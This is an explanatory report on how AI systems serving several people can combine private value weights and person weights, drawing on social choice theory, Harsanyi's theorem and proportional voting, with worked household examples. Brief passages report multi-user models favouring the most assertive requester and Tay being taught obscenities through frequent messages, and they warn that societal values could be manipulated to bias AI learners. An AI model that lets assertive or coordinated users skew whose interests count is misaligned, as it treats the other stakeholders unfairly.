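# Combining people's value weights in multi-agent AI systems when the weights are private

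## What does it mean for value weights to be private?

Value weights are numbers that represent how much a person cares about each of several values, such as cost, safety or fairness, when those values conflict. An AI system often acts for several people, and two people who both care about cost and safety may disagree about how much safety to give up for a given saving. Whoever builds the system has to combine their priorities, usually without seeing them. People may keep their weights to themselves, they may never have put their priorities into numbers, or nobody may have asked. Deciding how to combine weights without seeing them involves both ethics and social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision. Economists have studied the incentive to misreport preferences, and computer scientists have studied how to learn preferences from behaviour and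 how to train several AI agents together.

In this report, a stakeholder is a person or organisation whose interests the system should serve. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for users and anyone else the AI's decisions affect. An agent is an AI system that acts for one or more stakeholders, alone or with others. The designer is whoever chooses the system's rules, its training objective or how it turns reports into decisions. The designer need not be human. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also counts as a designer a higher-order agent that sets the rules for how other agents coordinate.

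### Values, scores and weights

A word like "sustainability" has no measurable meaning until somebody decides how to measure it, for instance by fuel burnt. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of scorings that does this a grounding. It says how well each option serves each value, before anyone weighs the values against each other. Write $g_k(x)$ for the score of option $x$ on value $k$, and $w_{ik}$ for the weight that stakeholder $i$ puts on that value. The stakeholder's utility is then the weighted sum of the scores:

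$$u_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, g_k(x), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

Their running example is a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (travel time) and −2.0 on sustainability (fuel use), while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability gets −5.6 from the city route and −5.4 from the highway. This driver takes the highway, which is slower but saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. Only the ratio of the weights affects this choice, so weights of 2 and 1 describe the same driver as weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

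Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units of measurement, as their own numbers show. If both fuel scores are halved, as they would be by a switch to a larger unit, the same two-to-one driver scores the city route at −4.6 and the highway at −4.8, and now drives through the city. Telling an AI system that time matters twice as much as fuel therefore gives it very little information unless the person and the system both know the scales.

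### Three households and an energy plan

Suppose three households must choose one energy plan together. Each plan has a score for cost saving and a score for carbon saving. The households agree on those scores and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

| Household | Weight on cost | Weight on carbon | Plan X (10, 0) | Plan Y (5.5, 5.5) | Plan Z (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 5.5 | 1 |
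| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Total | | | 16 | 16.5 | 14 |

A designer who sees the weights and wants the largest total picks Y by a small margin. Because the scores are the same for all three households, the totals depend only on the sum of the cost weights, which is 1.6 here. Y wins if that sum is between 1.35 and 1.65, X wins if it is higher, and Z wins if it is lower. If household C had put 0.3 on cost instead of 0.2, the sum would have been 1.7 and X would have won, so a small mistake about one household's weights can change the decision. Y is worth 5.5 to every household whatever its weights, because Y's two scores are equal and each household's weights add up to one. A designer who cannot see the weights is therefore uncertain only about the values of X and Z.

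### Weights inside a person and weights between people

The bottom row of the table contains a second set of weights that are easy to miss, because they all equal one. In general a designer who adds up utilities computes

$$W(x) = \sum_i p_i\, u_i(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the person weight of stakeholder $i$: how much that stakeholder's welfare counts in the total. Any rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for each outcome is a social welfare function, and the weighted total is the simplest one. Count household A double, perhaps because twice as many people live there, and the totals become 25, 22 and 15. X wins. Nobody's opinion about cost or carbon has changed.

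People confuse the two kinds of weight partly because the algebra can merge them. Substituting the formula for $u_i$ into the formula for $W$ turns the group's total into a weighted sum of the original scores, just like the utility of one person with blended weights. With A counted twice, the blended weight on cost is 0.625. An engineer who finds 0.625 in a training objective cannot tell whether the stakeholders lean towards cost or somebody decided that A matters more. If the number is wrong, correcting the stakeholders' own weights requires better information about what they care about, while correcting A's weight in the total requires an argument about how much each person should count.

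Careless scaling causes the same confusion by accident. If household A writes its weights as 1.8 and 0.2, it still ranks the plans the same way, but its influence on the total doubles and X wins again. Making everyone's weights add up to one prevents this, but it is still a decision about how much influence each household gets. Household B's utilities then differ by only half a point (from 5 to 5.5), while A's differ by eight. The weights can't show whether B really cares so little about the outcome, because they record only how B trades cost against carbon, not how much either matters to B compared with how much it matters to A.

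Vamplew and colleagues distinguish the layers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a list of scores instead of a single reward. The scores may represent values, in which case their weights are value weights, or individual stakeholders, in which case they are person weights. A system may also have both layers, with a personal utility function for each stakeholder and a system-level function that aggregates the results. This last arrangement is needed for the household example, and in 2024 they knew of no agent that had it. They also discuss an aggregation rule called the generalised Gini function, which adds another set of weights. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the greatest weight, so a person's weight depends on their position in the order and can change when that position does.

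### One system for many people, or an agent for each

Developers have mostly built AI assistants for neither case. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes how standard chat formats give human input a single "user" role, and how training on human preferences commonly combines the feedback into one objective. An assistant shared by several people needs an explicit rule for handling conflicts between them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that training for one user doesn't provide this rule, and that models may instead favour whoever words a request most assertively or speaks in the most frequent role. The assistant would then, in effect, be using person weights that nobody chose.

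The other arrangement gives every stakeholder a separate agent. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial of this that the AI company Anthropic ran with 69 of its employees in December 2025. Its model Claude interviewed each employee about what they would buy or sell and at what price. Agents acting for the employees then haggled in a private marketplace for a week without consulting them. The agents closed 186 deals, and the outcome came from their bargaining rather than from a designer adding up everyone's utility.

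Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, sort such systems by two features. The first is the reward, which here means the list of value scores an agent receives. All agents receive the same list under team reward, and each receives its own under individual reward. The second is whose interests the agents serve when they use those scores. Under team utility, all agents serve one interest, and under individual utility, each serves its own stakeholder's. Under social-choice utility, the stakeholders' utilities still differ, but the agents aim to improve some measure of welfare across all stakeholders.

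| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social-choice utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Agents working for a single company | Friends whose agents must agree on a joint holiday | An outside observer who wants the friends' holiday to be fair |
| Individual reward | Ruled out | Commuters who each choose between taxi and train | An auction whose rules weigh the bids and a fair payment to each bidder |

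The survey rules out individual reward with team utility, which leaves five settings. Agents that receive different scores would generally have different utilities, even if they all had the same utility function. The three households have a team reward, since one plan with one pair of scores applies to them all. They belong under social-choice utility if a designer maximises the total, but would fall under individual utility if each household sent an agent to bargain.

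The problem is much easier when everyone receives the same scores, because everyone can then agree to rule out any plan that another plan beats on every value. Such a plan is not Pareto efficient, meaning that another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. This rules out none of X, Y and Z, since A likes X best, B likes Y and C likes Z. With individual rewards, Rădulescu and colleagues note, a joint course of action can be the best available for one agent and clearly inferior for another. *MOMAland* (2024), a collection of test problems for this kind of learning, describes the combination of individual rewards and unknown utility functions as an important open challenge.

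The commuters in the table show why agents need to know about each other's weights. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, a train costs 5 and takes 30, and two people who both choose the taxi split the fare. For a commuter who puts 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time, the shared taxi is worth −10, the train −12.5, and a taxi alone −17. She therefore wants the taxi if the other commuter takes it and the train otherwise. If both have these weights, there are two equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. In one, both take the taxi, and in the other, both take the train. Both commuters prefer the first. But someone who puts 0.9 on cost takes the train regardless of what the other does, and a commuter who takes the taxi because she wrongly expects such a person to share it pays the whole fare.

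A designer can try to get around this by asking people for their weights. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, sometimes with payments attached, and it is usually designed so that nobody has a reason to lie. Rădulescu and colleagues add that when several values are involved, people may find it very hard or impossible to state their utility function. In that case, they cannot report it truthfully, however good the incentives are. Auctions for a single good largely avoid this problem.

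### Degrees of knowledge

Weights can be private from the designer, from the other agents, and even from the agent that acts for the stakeholder. In Project Deal, for example, the interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. An observability assumption must therefore specify both who doesn't know the weights and how much they don't know. There are roughly six cases from the designer's side.

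In the easiest case, the designer knows the weights and only has to make the ethical choice of a social welfare function and compute the best option. The problem is a little harder when the designer has to infer the weights from context. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of train tickets: a traveller who is short of time will probably care more about punctuality than price, and one who books far in advance will probably care more about price. The paper treats an agent's weights as a fixed function of what that agent observes. This works only as far as the function is right, and it could miss relevant differences, such as how much money two equally hurried travellers have.

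Stakeholders can instead report their weights to the designer, who then has exact figures but can't be sure the stakeholders reported them honestly. A household that wants X has a reason to overstate how much it cares about cost.

The designer can also learn about weights from people's choices, though a choice reveals only a range, while a report gives a figure. When household A picks X over Y, the designer learns that ten times A's cost weight exceeds 5.5, so the weight is above 0.55, but can't tell whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. An advantage is that people can choose without knowing their own weights. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a seriously ill patient who could hardly state in advance how many side effects a better chance of a cure is worth, but who can choose from a set of treatments. Finding out people's weights by asking questions, offering choices or watching behaviour is called elicitation.

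In a case with less information, the designer knows only how weights are distributed in the population. If a survey shows cost weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, each household's expected weight is 0.5. The expected totals for X, Y and Z are then 15, 16.5 and 15, so Y is the sensible choice. Separate agents who know only the distribution of one another's weights are in what game theorists call a Bayesian game.

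The last case is a designer who has no probability distribution over the weights. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) models a designer who allocates resources across the divisions of a firm. This designer has a probabilistic belief about each division's circumstances but none about how the agent on the other side trades the divisions off, and so looks for the rule with the best worst case. The model is useful here because it separates having a probabilistic belief from having none, which people often lump together as "uncertainty", and shows that one designer can be in both states at once about different things. Applied to the households, worst-case reasoning also selects Y, which guarantees a total of 16.5, while X and Z could each turn out to be worth nothing to anybody. Y happens to be the right choice for A, B and C. But the same reasoning would also select Y for three households that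 all put 0.9 on cost, giving them 16.5 when X would have given them 27.

Extra information can't hurt a designer who computes the total, because the designer can ignore it, but it can hurt agents that bargain with each other. In *Who Should Know What*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents trade two goods, each agent with private values per unit and instructions to maximise its own gain. An agent saw only its own values, or also the other side's ranking of the goods, or also the other side's exact values. Going from rankings to exact values raised the gains realised by agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, but lowered those of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8%. The GPT-6 Sol agents also made more counteroffers that increased their own gain at the expense of the total. Privacy between agents is therefore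 sometimes worth keeping, but it isn't possible to tell in advance for which models.

### What the weighted sum leaves out

The linear formula is convenient, but Vamplew and colleagues caution that it may miss the behaviour people intended. Thresholds are the clearest example. Suppose household A cannot pay its bills unless the plan scores at least 6 on cost saving, so Y and Z are worth nothing to it. The totals become 16, 11 and 13, and the compromise, which won before, comes last. No pair of weights for A reproduces this, because a weighted sum always lets a gain on one value offset a loss on another.

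A preference for balance is also hard to express. If Y's scores were 4.5 and 4.5, no household with linear utility would choose it, whatever its weights, because either X or Z would always be worth at least 5 to that household. Yet someone who dislikes extremes could reasonably prefer Y to both X and Z. A designer could still fit weights to that person's choices, but the weights would predict X or Z instead of Y.

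When utility is nonlinear, the order of averaging and computing utility also matters. Rădulescu and colleagues contrast a commuter who must keep to a monthly budget with one who cannot be late on any single day. For the first, the system should average the outcomes and then compute the utility; for the second, it should compute each day's utility and then average. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, which is a large part of why engineers like it.

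Rights and duties are the hardest claims to express as weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state that their model is consequentialist, meaning that it judges options by how far they promote each value and forbids none as such. A weight on privacy therefore can't capture a stakeholder's view that an AI system must never disclose a medical record, whatever the saving. With any weight below one, a large enough gain in other values could justify disclosure, and a weight of one would mean indifference to everything else. Designers usually treat such claims as constraints that rule out some options, then apply the weights to the rest.

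The formula also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people within a society mostly agree on what values mean, with medicine as their example, and let only the weights vary from person to person. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) instead gives each agent its own table of scores as well as its own weights. Private scores make private weights harder to infer. For example, a household that turns down plan Z may care little about carbon, or it may care a great deal but doubt that Z saves any.

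## Whose preferences should count, and how much?

Even if the designer of the energy system knew all three households' value weights exactly, the choice of plan would still depend on the person weights. The designer can't get these from a questionnaire, so somebody has to decide on ethical grounds how much A should count relative to C.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, splits the decision into standing (whose values the system takes into account), measurement (how to find out what those people value) and aggregation (how to combine their answers into one view for the system to act on). Baum was responding to proposals that developers should avoid imposing their own ethics by building an AI that learns its values from society. He objects that society has no single view to learn, because the result depends on these three choices. Developers can't leave the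 choices to the AI either, since any procedure for making them already needs participants and rules. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

For example, if a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, it gives standing to them but not to the people who live with its pollution. Suppose one passenger cares about the environment but drives fast. A system that watches her drive will learn to go fast, while one that asks her how she should drive will learn to save energy. Baum thinks either preference could be considered her true view. Different methods can give very different results. In 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present, he reports, the estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which means caring more about later gains than earlier ones, to infinity, which means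 not caring about later gains at all. Some of that spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods.

Aggregation can go wrong even when nobody has chosen a rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, which in effect gave people one vote per message, and a small group taught it obscenities by writing often.

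Developers of language models also decide whose preferences count when they hire people to rate a model's answers and train it on the ratings. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that developers have recruited raters through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. This process does not ensure that the raters resemble the people the system will affect. The paper suggests drawing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate to someone they trust.

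### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with these premises:

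1. Each stakeholder's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Numerical utilities then exist such that a lottery ranks higher for the stakeholder exactly when its average utility is higher.
2. The overall ranking, which says what is better for the group, satisfies the same axioms.
3. If every stakeholder ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the overall ranking. If at least one of them also ranks it strictly higher, so does the overall ranking. (This is a version of the Pareto principle.)

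It follows that a weighted sum with positive weights represents the overall ranking:

$$W(x) = \sum_i p_i\, u_i(x), \qquad p_i > 0$$

If each stakeholder's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the Pareto principle implies that the lotteries are equally good for the group. The group's score can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two, and by premise 2 the group's score is also the average of its two scores. A score that behaves this way for every mixture must be linear in the individual utilities, so it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

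The theorem requires utilities that describe choices between lotteries as well as between plans. Household A's utilities for X, Y and Z were 9, 5.5 and 1. If these meet the requirement, A is indifferent between getting Y for sure and taking a 56.25% chance of X with Z otherwise. Value weights don't guarantee that the utilities meet it. A might dread Z so much that it would demand a 90% chance of X before giving up a certain Y, and the designer would then have to change A's utilities before using them in the theorem.

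The theorem requires every person's weight to be positive but places no other limits on the weights. Plan Y wins if everyone has equal weight, and X wins if A counts twice. If C counts three times, Z wins with a total of 30, against 27.5 for Y and 20 for X. All of these rankings satisfy every premise, so citing Harsanyi in support of a weighted sum gives a designer no reason to prefer one plan to another. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that he established only a weighted form of utilitarianism.

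d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, discuss a related objection from the economist Amartya Sen. Harsanyi's theorem starts from one fixed set of utility functions, so nothing in it stops the person weights from changing when the utilities change. A rule that cut C's weight whenever C cared more about carbon would still look like a weighted sum on any one occasion. To exclude such rules, d'Aspremont and Mongin let the utility scales vary and add a condition called anonymity: a utility of 9 for A and 2 for C must be exactly as good as 2 for A and 9 for C. Anonymity, a Pareto condition and the independence axiom of expected utility theory together imply equal weights. But anonymity is a reasonable demand only if a point of utility means the same for A as for C, and somebody has to establish that first.

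The premises also have critics. Suppose the person weights make X and Z equally good. Premise 2 then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than imposing X, although many people would think the coin toss fairer to C. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. This person is comparing gains in utility, which is also necessary for adding up utilities. A rule that favours the worst-off person instead requires comparing levels of utility, to identify who that person is. Harsanyi cites Sen for the point that one kind of comparison might be possible without the other.

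In Harsanyi's view, people's utilities differ because of their genes, education and experience. If psychologists knew the laws connecting these to satisfaction, they could calculate anyone's utility from that person's circumstances and character. We can only guess at those laws, so our comparisons are often wrong, but he denies that this makes them meaningless. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons, using an old idea for a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive.

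These defences work best for satisfactions people feel, such as enjoying a concert or a warm flat. They help less with household C's concern about carbon, which may be a moral view about what happens to strangers and may bring C no pleasure. Harsanyi conceded a similar limit for admirers of very esoteric abstract art, since an outsider may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it.

Sen also objected that utilities derived from lotteries need not measure well-being, even within one life. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so there was no definite quantity that Harsanyi's numbers could fail to match. Her reply does not settle how to compare well-being between people, an issue she explicitly sets aside.

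A designer still sets person weights by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best, although this can seem like a neutral way to avoid the comparison. A's utilities run from 1 to 9, so rescaling divides A's differences by 8. B's run only from 5 to 5.5, so rescaling doubles B's differences, and each original point of B's utility now counts sixteen times as much as a point of A's.

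| Household | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z | Implied person weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Total | 1 | 2.15 | 1 | |

Y wins again, by a much larger margin. The scaling can also change the winner. If C puts 0.3 on cost instead of 0.2, X beats Y by 17 to 16.5 on the original totals, but Y beats X by about 2.19 to 1 on the rescaled totals. Rescaling makes B's half-point preference for Y count as much as A's eight-point preference for X over Z. Equalising the variance of each household's utilities instead of the range has a similar effect, with B counting about fourteen times as much as A.

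The implied weights also depend on which options are available. Adding a plan that saves neither money nor carbon, which nobody would choose, gives every household an option with a utility of 0. This widens A's range to 9 and B's to 5.5, so B counts about 1.6 times as much as A instead of sixteen times.

Making the value weights add up to one is a kind of range scaling. It gives every household 0 for a plan that scores zero on both values and 10 for a plan that scores ten on both. This means assuming that the difference between those two plans is worth the same to every household.

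### Equal weight, stakes and need

One argument for equal weights is that a developer has no obvious right to decide that one household matters more than another. Baum traces much of the appeal of learning values from society to the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Equal weights also don't require investigating anyone's circumstances, so nobody gains by exaggerating them. Harsanyi supported equal weights with a thought experiment in which an impartial observer ranks outcomes while having an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people involved. The observer would have a one-third chance of living in each of the three households, and so would weigh them equally.

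"Equal weight" can mean equal weight for each household or for each unit of welfare, however. Suppose C lives in the building all year, while A and B use their flats for four months each. If the utilities measured welfare over the whole year, C's would be three times as large as in the earlier table, and a total that counted every unit of welfare equally would select Z. Because each household's value weights add up to one, they don't reflect how long it lives with the plan, so the designer has to account for this by tripling C's person weight. This treats units of welfare equally, although it looks like favouritism to anyone who expects each household to have one vote.

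In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey base a theory of democracy on the principle that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough. On their view, equal votes suit general elections because everyone has roughly similar stakes in them, but when a decision affects a few people deeply and the rest hardly at all, giving everyone an equal vote is disrespectful to those few. They also argue that proportionality supports autonomy, because people have more control over their own lives when they have most power over the decisions that affect them most. They derive individual rights from the same principle, since it implies that a choice affecting only one person belongs to that person alone.

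They also prove that a majority vote between two options picks the one with the higher total welfare if everyone votes according to their interests and each vote is weighted in proportion to the difference between the options for that person's interests. In a vote between Y and Z, A and B prefer Y and C prefers Z, so Y wins by two households to one when votes count equally. But A has 4.5 points at stake and B has 0.5, while C has 2.5 for three times as long, or 7.5. Z therefore wins the weighted vote by 7.5 to 5, the same margin of 2.5 as in the welfare totals. The proof is short, because adding up the stakes on each side is the same as adding up the gains and losses. This also means that the rule doesn't save the designer any work, since setting the weights requires knowing how much each person stands to gain or lose, which is partly what the designer was holding the vote to find out.

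Under the all-affected principle, a related view in political theory, people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey, Robert Goodin accepts the principle even if it gives everyone in the world a vote. The principle doesn't specify how much say each person should have. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue for weights proportional to how much each decision affects a person. Their example has three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. Every proposal loses two to one if votes are equal, but all three pass if votes are proportional.

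Goodin and Ana Tanasoca prefer to give everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. C could then put a large share into the energy plan but would have less left for the next dispute. That discourages exaggeration, which is useful when the designer can't see anyone's stakes. But it disadvantages people with a lot at stake in many decisions, such as a tenant whose landlord, employer and council all use the same system, because they have to spread the same total more thinly. Goodin and Tanasoca worry that proportional weights would give people with more property more votes. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money isn't always a strong interest, since a billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a poor community's way of life depends. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

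Some people would consider more than stakes and give priority to the worse off. They hold that a gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem allows for this by applying a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, to each person's welfare before adding. Suppose A starts with a welfare of 0, while B and C start with 20 each. With equal weights and no concave function, the totals are 56 for X, 56.5 for Y and 54 for Z, so Y wins. If the designer takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding, the totals are 12.69, 12.44 and 11.29, and A's preferred plan, X, wins. This seems right if A is poor and the others are comfortable. But this method requires comparing levels of welfare, and a household's value weights don't show how well off it is.

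This view can conflict with people's own preferences about risk. Suppose that someone who starts at 0, and whose choice affects nobody else, can take either a sure gain of 4 or an even chance of gaining 10. The person prefers the gamble, which has an expected gain of 5. A designer who averages the square roots of the possible outcomes gets 1.58 for the gamble and 2 for the sure gain, and so overrules the only person affected. This violates Harsanyi's Pareto premise. Some egalitarians accept the violation because they care about how people's lives actually turn out. Angell and Huseby want to keep priority for the worse off out of voting weights and leave social justice to other institutions. But they also say that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, which brings back much of that priority.

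### When stakeholders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop that assumption. They ask which policies are Pareto efficient for an AI system that serves several people when each person judges the policies by their own beliefs. They prove that such a system must give more weight over time to the people whose beliefs better predicted what it observes:

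$$p_i(t) \propto p_i(0)\, P_i(\text{observations up to } t)$$

Here $p_i(0)$ is stakeholder $i$'s initial person weight, and $P_i$ is the probability that stakeholder $i$ assigned in advance to the system's later observations, given its actions. The system also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed and we get Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

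In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the colour.

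With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's from 1:1 to 9:1. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. With fixed weights, the cake's colour doesn't affect the robot's choice, except when options tie. Bob gets the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot splits it if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Alice gets it all if her weight is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could break the tie by colour, but one of the two would still expect no more than 20.

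The shift is arguably fair, because Alice and Bob both want it and each would judge themselves worse off without it. Critch and Russell add that people, companies or countries may be more willing to share one AI system, instead of racing to build their own, if they expect the shared system to do well according to their own beliefs.

However, the bet always reduces total utility. Splitting the cake yields 40 points and giving it all to one person yields 30, whatever the colour. Alice and Bob together expect 54 points from a policy that can only deliver 30, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. If the true chance of red is 50%, each can expect only 15. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. A designer who agrees would use one set of probabilities for everybody, and the weights would stay fixed. Someone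 would then have to choose the probabilities, and a stakeholder who distrusts the designer's forecasts might reasonably prefer the bet.

Small differences in accuracy also compound. If Alice gave each of ten events a 60% probability, Bob gave each 50%, and all ten happen, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. Someone who gave zero probability to an event that then happens permanently loses all influence. Good forecasts often come from education and access to data, so this shift in influence could resemble John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject as unacceptable.

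The shift seems fair for two investment firms that understand the terms and could have declined them. It is much harder to defend for the households, who wanted an energy plan and never agreed to stake their influence on a forecast. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know one another's beliefs when they set up the system, which is unlikely when even their priorities are private. They acknowledge that the deal works only if the losers still uphold it after the bet is settled.

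### People who cannot report

Many of those an AI system affects can't tell it what they value. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, and leaving them out could skew a system's values because young people differ from their elders on some moral questions. Neither future people nor cows can answer a survey. A system could watch cows' behaviour or scan their brains, but its developers would have to make sweeping assumptions to infer values from the results. Baum gives the example of a robot that manages livestock and learns its values only from the farm's managers. It could treat the animals worse than human farmhands do because it would lack the farmhands' sympathy.

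Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives. A representative supplies value weights, while the person weight is a separate decision, and confusing the two can give the representative extra votes. Suppose household C consists of a parent and two children, and the designer counts each of them. If the parent reports the same weights for all three, C's priorities count three times and plan Z wins. That result is correct if the children would have agreed, but it gives one adult three votes if the parent only repeated their own opinion.

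Future people raise this problem on a much larger scale. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive, so counting them equally might let their proxies decide almost everything. Leaving them out could let the present generation use up resources and pollute at their expense. Their interests could also be counted twice, for example if C puts 0.8 on carbon for the sake of people not yet born and the designer gives those people a proxy too. The designer could avoid this by asking C only about its own welfare, but C might then fairly object that the system is ignoring its moral views.

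Baum also considers AI systems whose own preferences might deserve to count. Anyone can copy software, so under a rule of one vote per individual, the copies could outvote everyone else. But denying them votes for that reason would be unjust if they had moral claims. Where AI agents only act for people, the designer can avoid the problem by counting stakeholders instead of agents, so that a household can't double its influence by running a second agent.

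### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

All the proposals so far combine what people prefer, or what is good for them, into one score. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference leaves out the reasons behind it, so a system that knows only that B prefers plan Y can't tell whether B cares about the neighbours or wants A to pay more. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that a person has no common scale on which to trade one for another, and numerical weights would then be more precise than the values they represent. Expected utility theory also places no limits on what people may want, so it counts spite like any other preference. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the stakeholders should negotiate those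 standards.

One reply is to use the preferences people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum doubts that this reliably helps, and points to the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children, which would end humanity. The designer would also have to decide whether people should do this imagined thinking alone or in a group, and for how long. These choices could change the results as much as switching survey methods could.

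Greaves's reading of Harsanyi suggests another reply. She takes the individual rankings in the theorem to describe what is better for each person, whether or not the person prefers it. The argument for a weighted sum still holds, and B's spite no longer counts if hurting A does B no good. But the designer now needs a theory of what is good for people and can no longer defer to what they say, which leaves people less protected against a designer who is paternalistic or mistaken. What people say they want isn't always a safe guide either. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias AI systems that learn from those values.

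The proposal to negotiate standards raises Baum's three questions again: who takes part, how they make their views known, and what happens if they disagree. Still, standards can leave less to weigh. The households might all agree that the energy system must never disclose when they are at home, and that it should ignore any wish to make a neighbour pay more. They would still have to choose between X, Y and Z, and if they couldn't agree, any rule for choosing would have to settle how much each household counts.

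## How can value weights be combined when everyone can see them?

If the three households publish their value weights, the designer can calculate each plan's exact utility to each household, but still needs a rule for turning those utilities into one decision. Suppose plan Y scores 5 on both values instead of 5.5.

| | Plan X (10, 0) | Plan Y (5, 5) | Plan Z (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 9 | 5 | 1 |
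| Household B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Household C | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Sum | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Product | 90 | 125 | 40 |

The utilitarian sum adds the utilities and picks X. Maximin picks the plan whose worst-off household does best, which is Y. The Nash product multiplies the utilities and also picks Y. The rules disagree even when all the weights and scores are known, so more information about them wouldn't settle which rule is right.

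### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theorists often start with less information than this, namely a ranking of the options from each person. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions, which Conitzer and colleagues describe in their paper on AI alignment:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
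2. The group's ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
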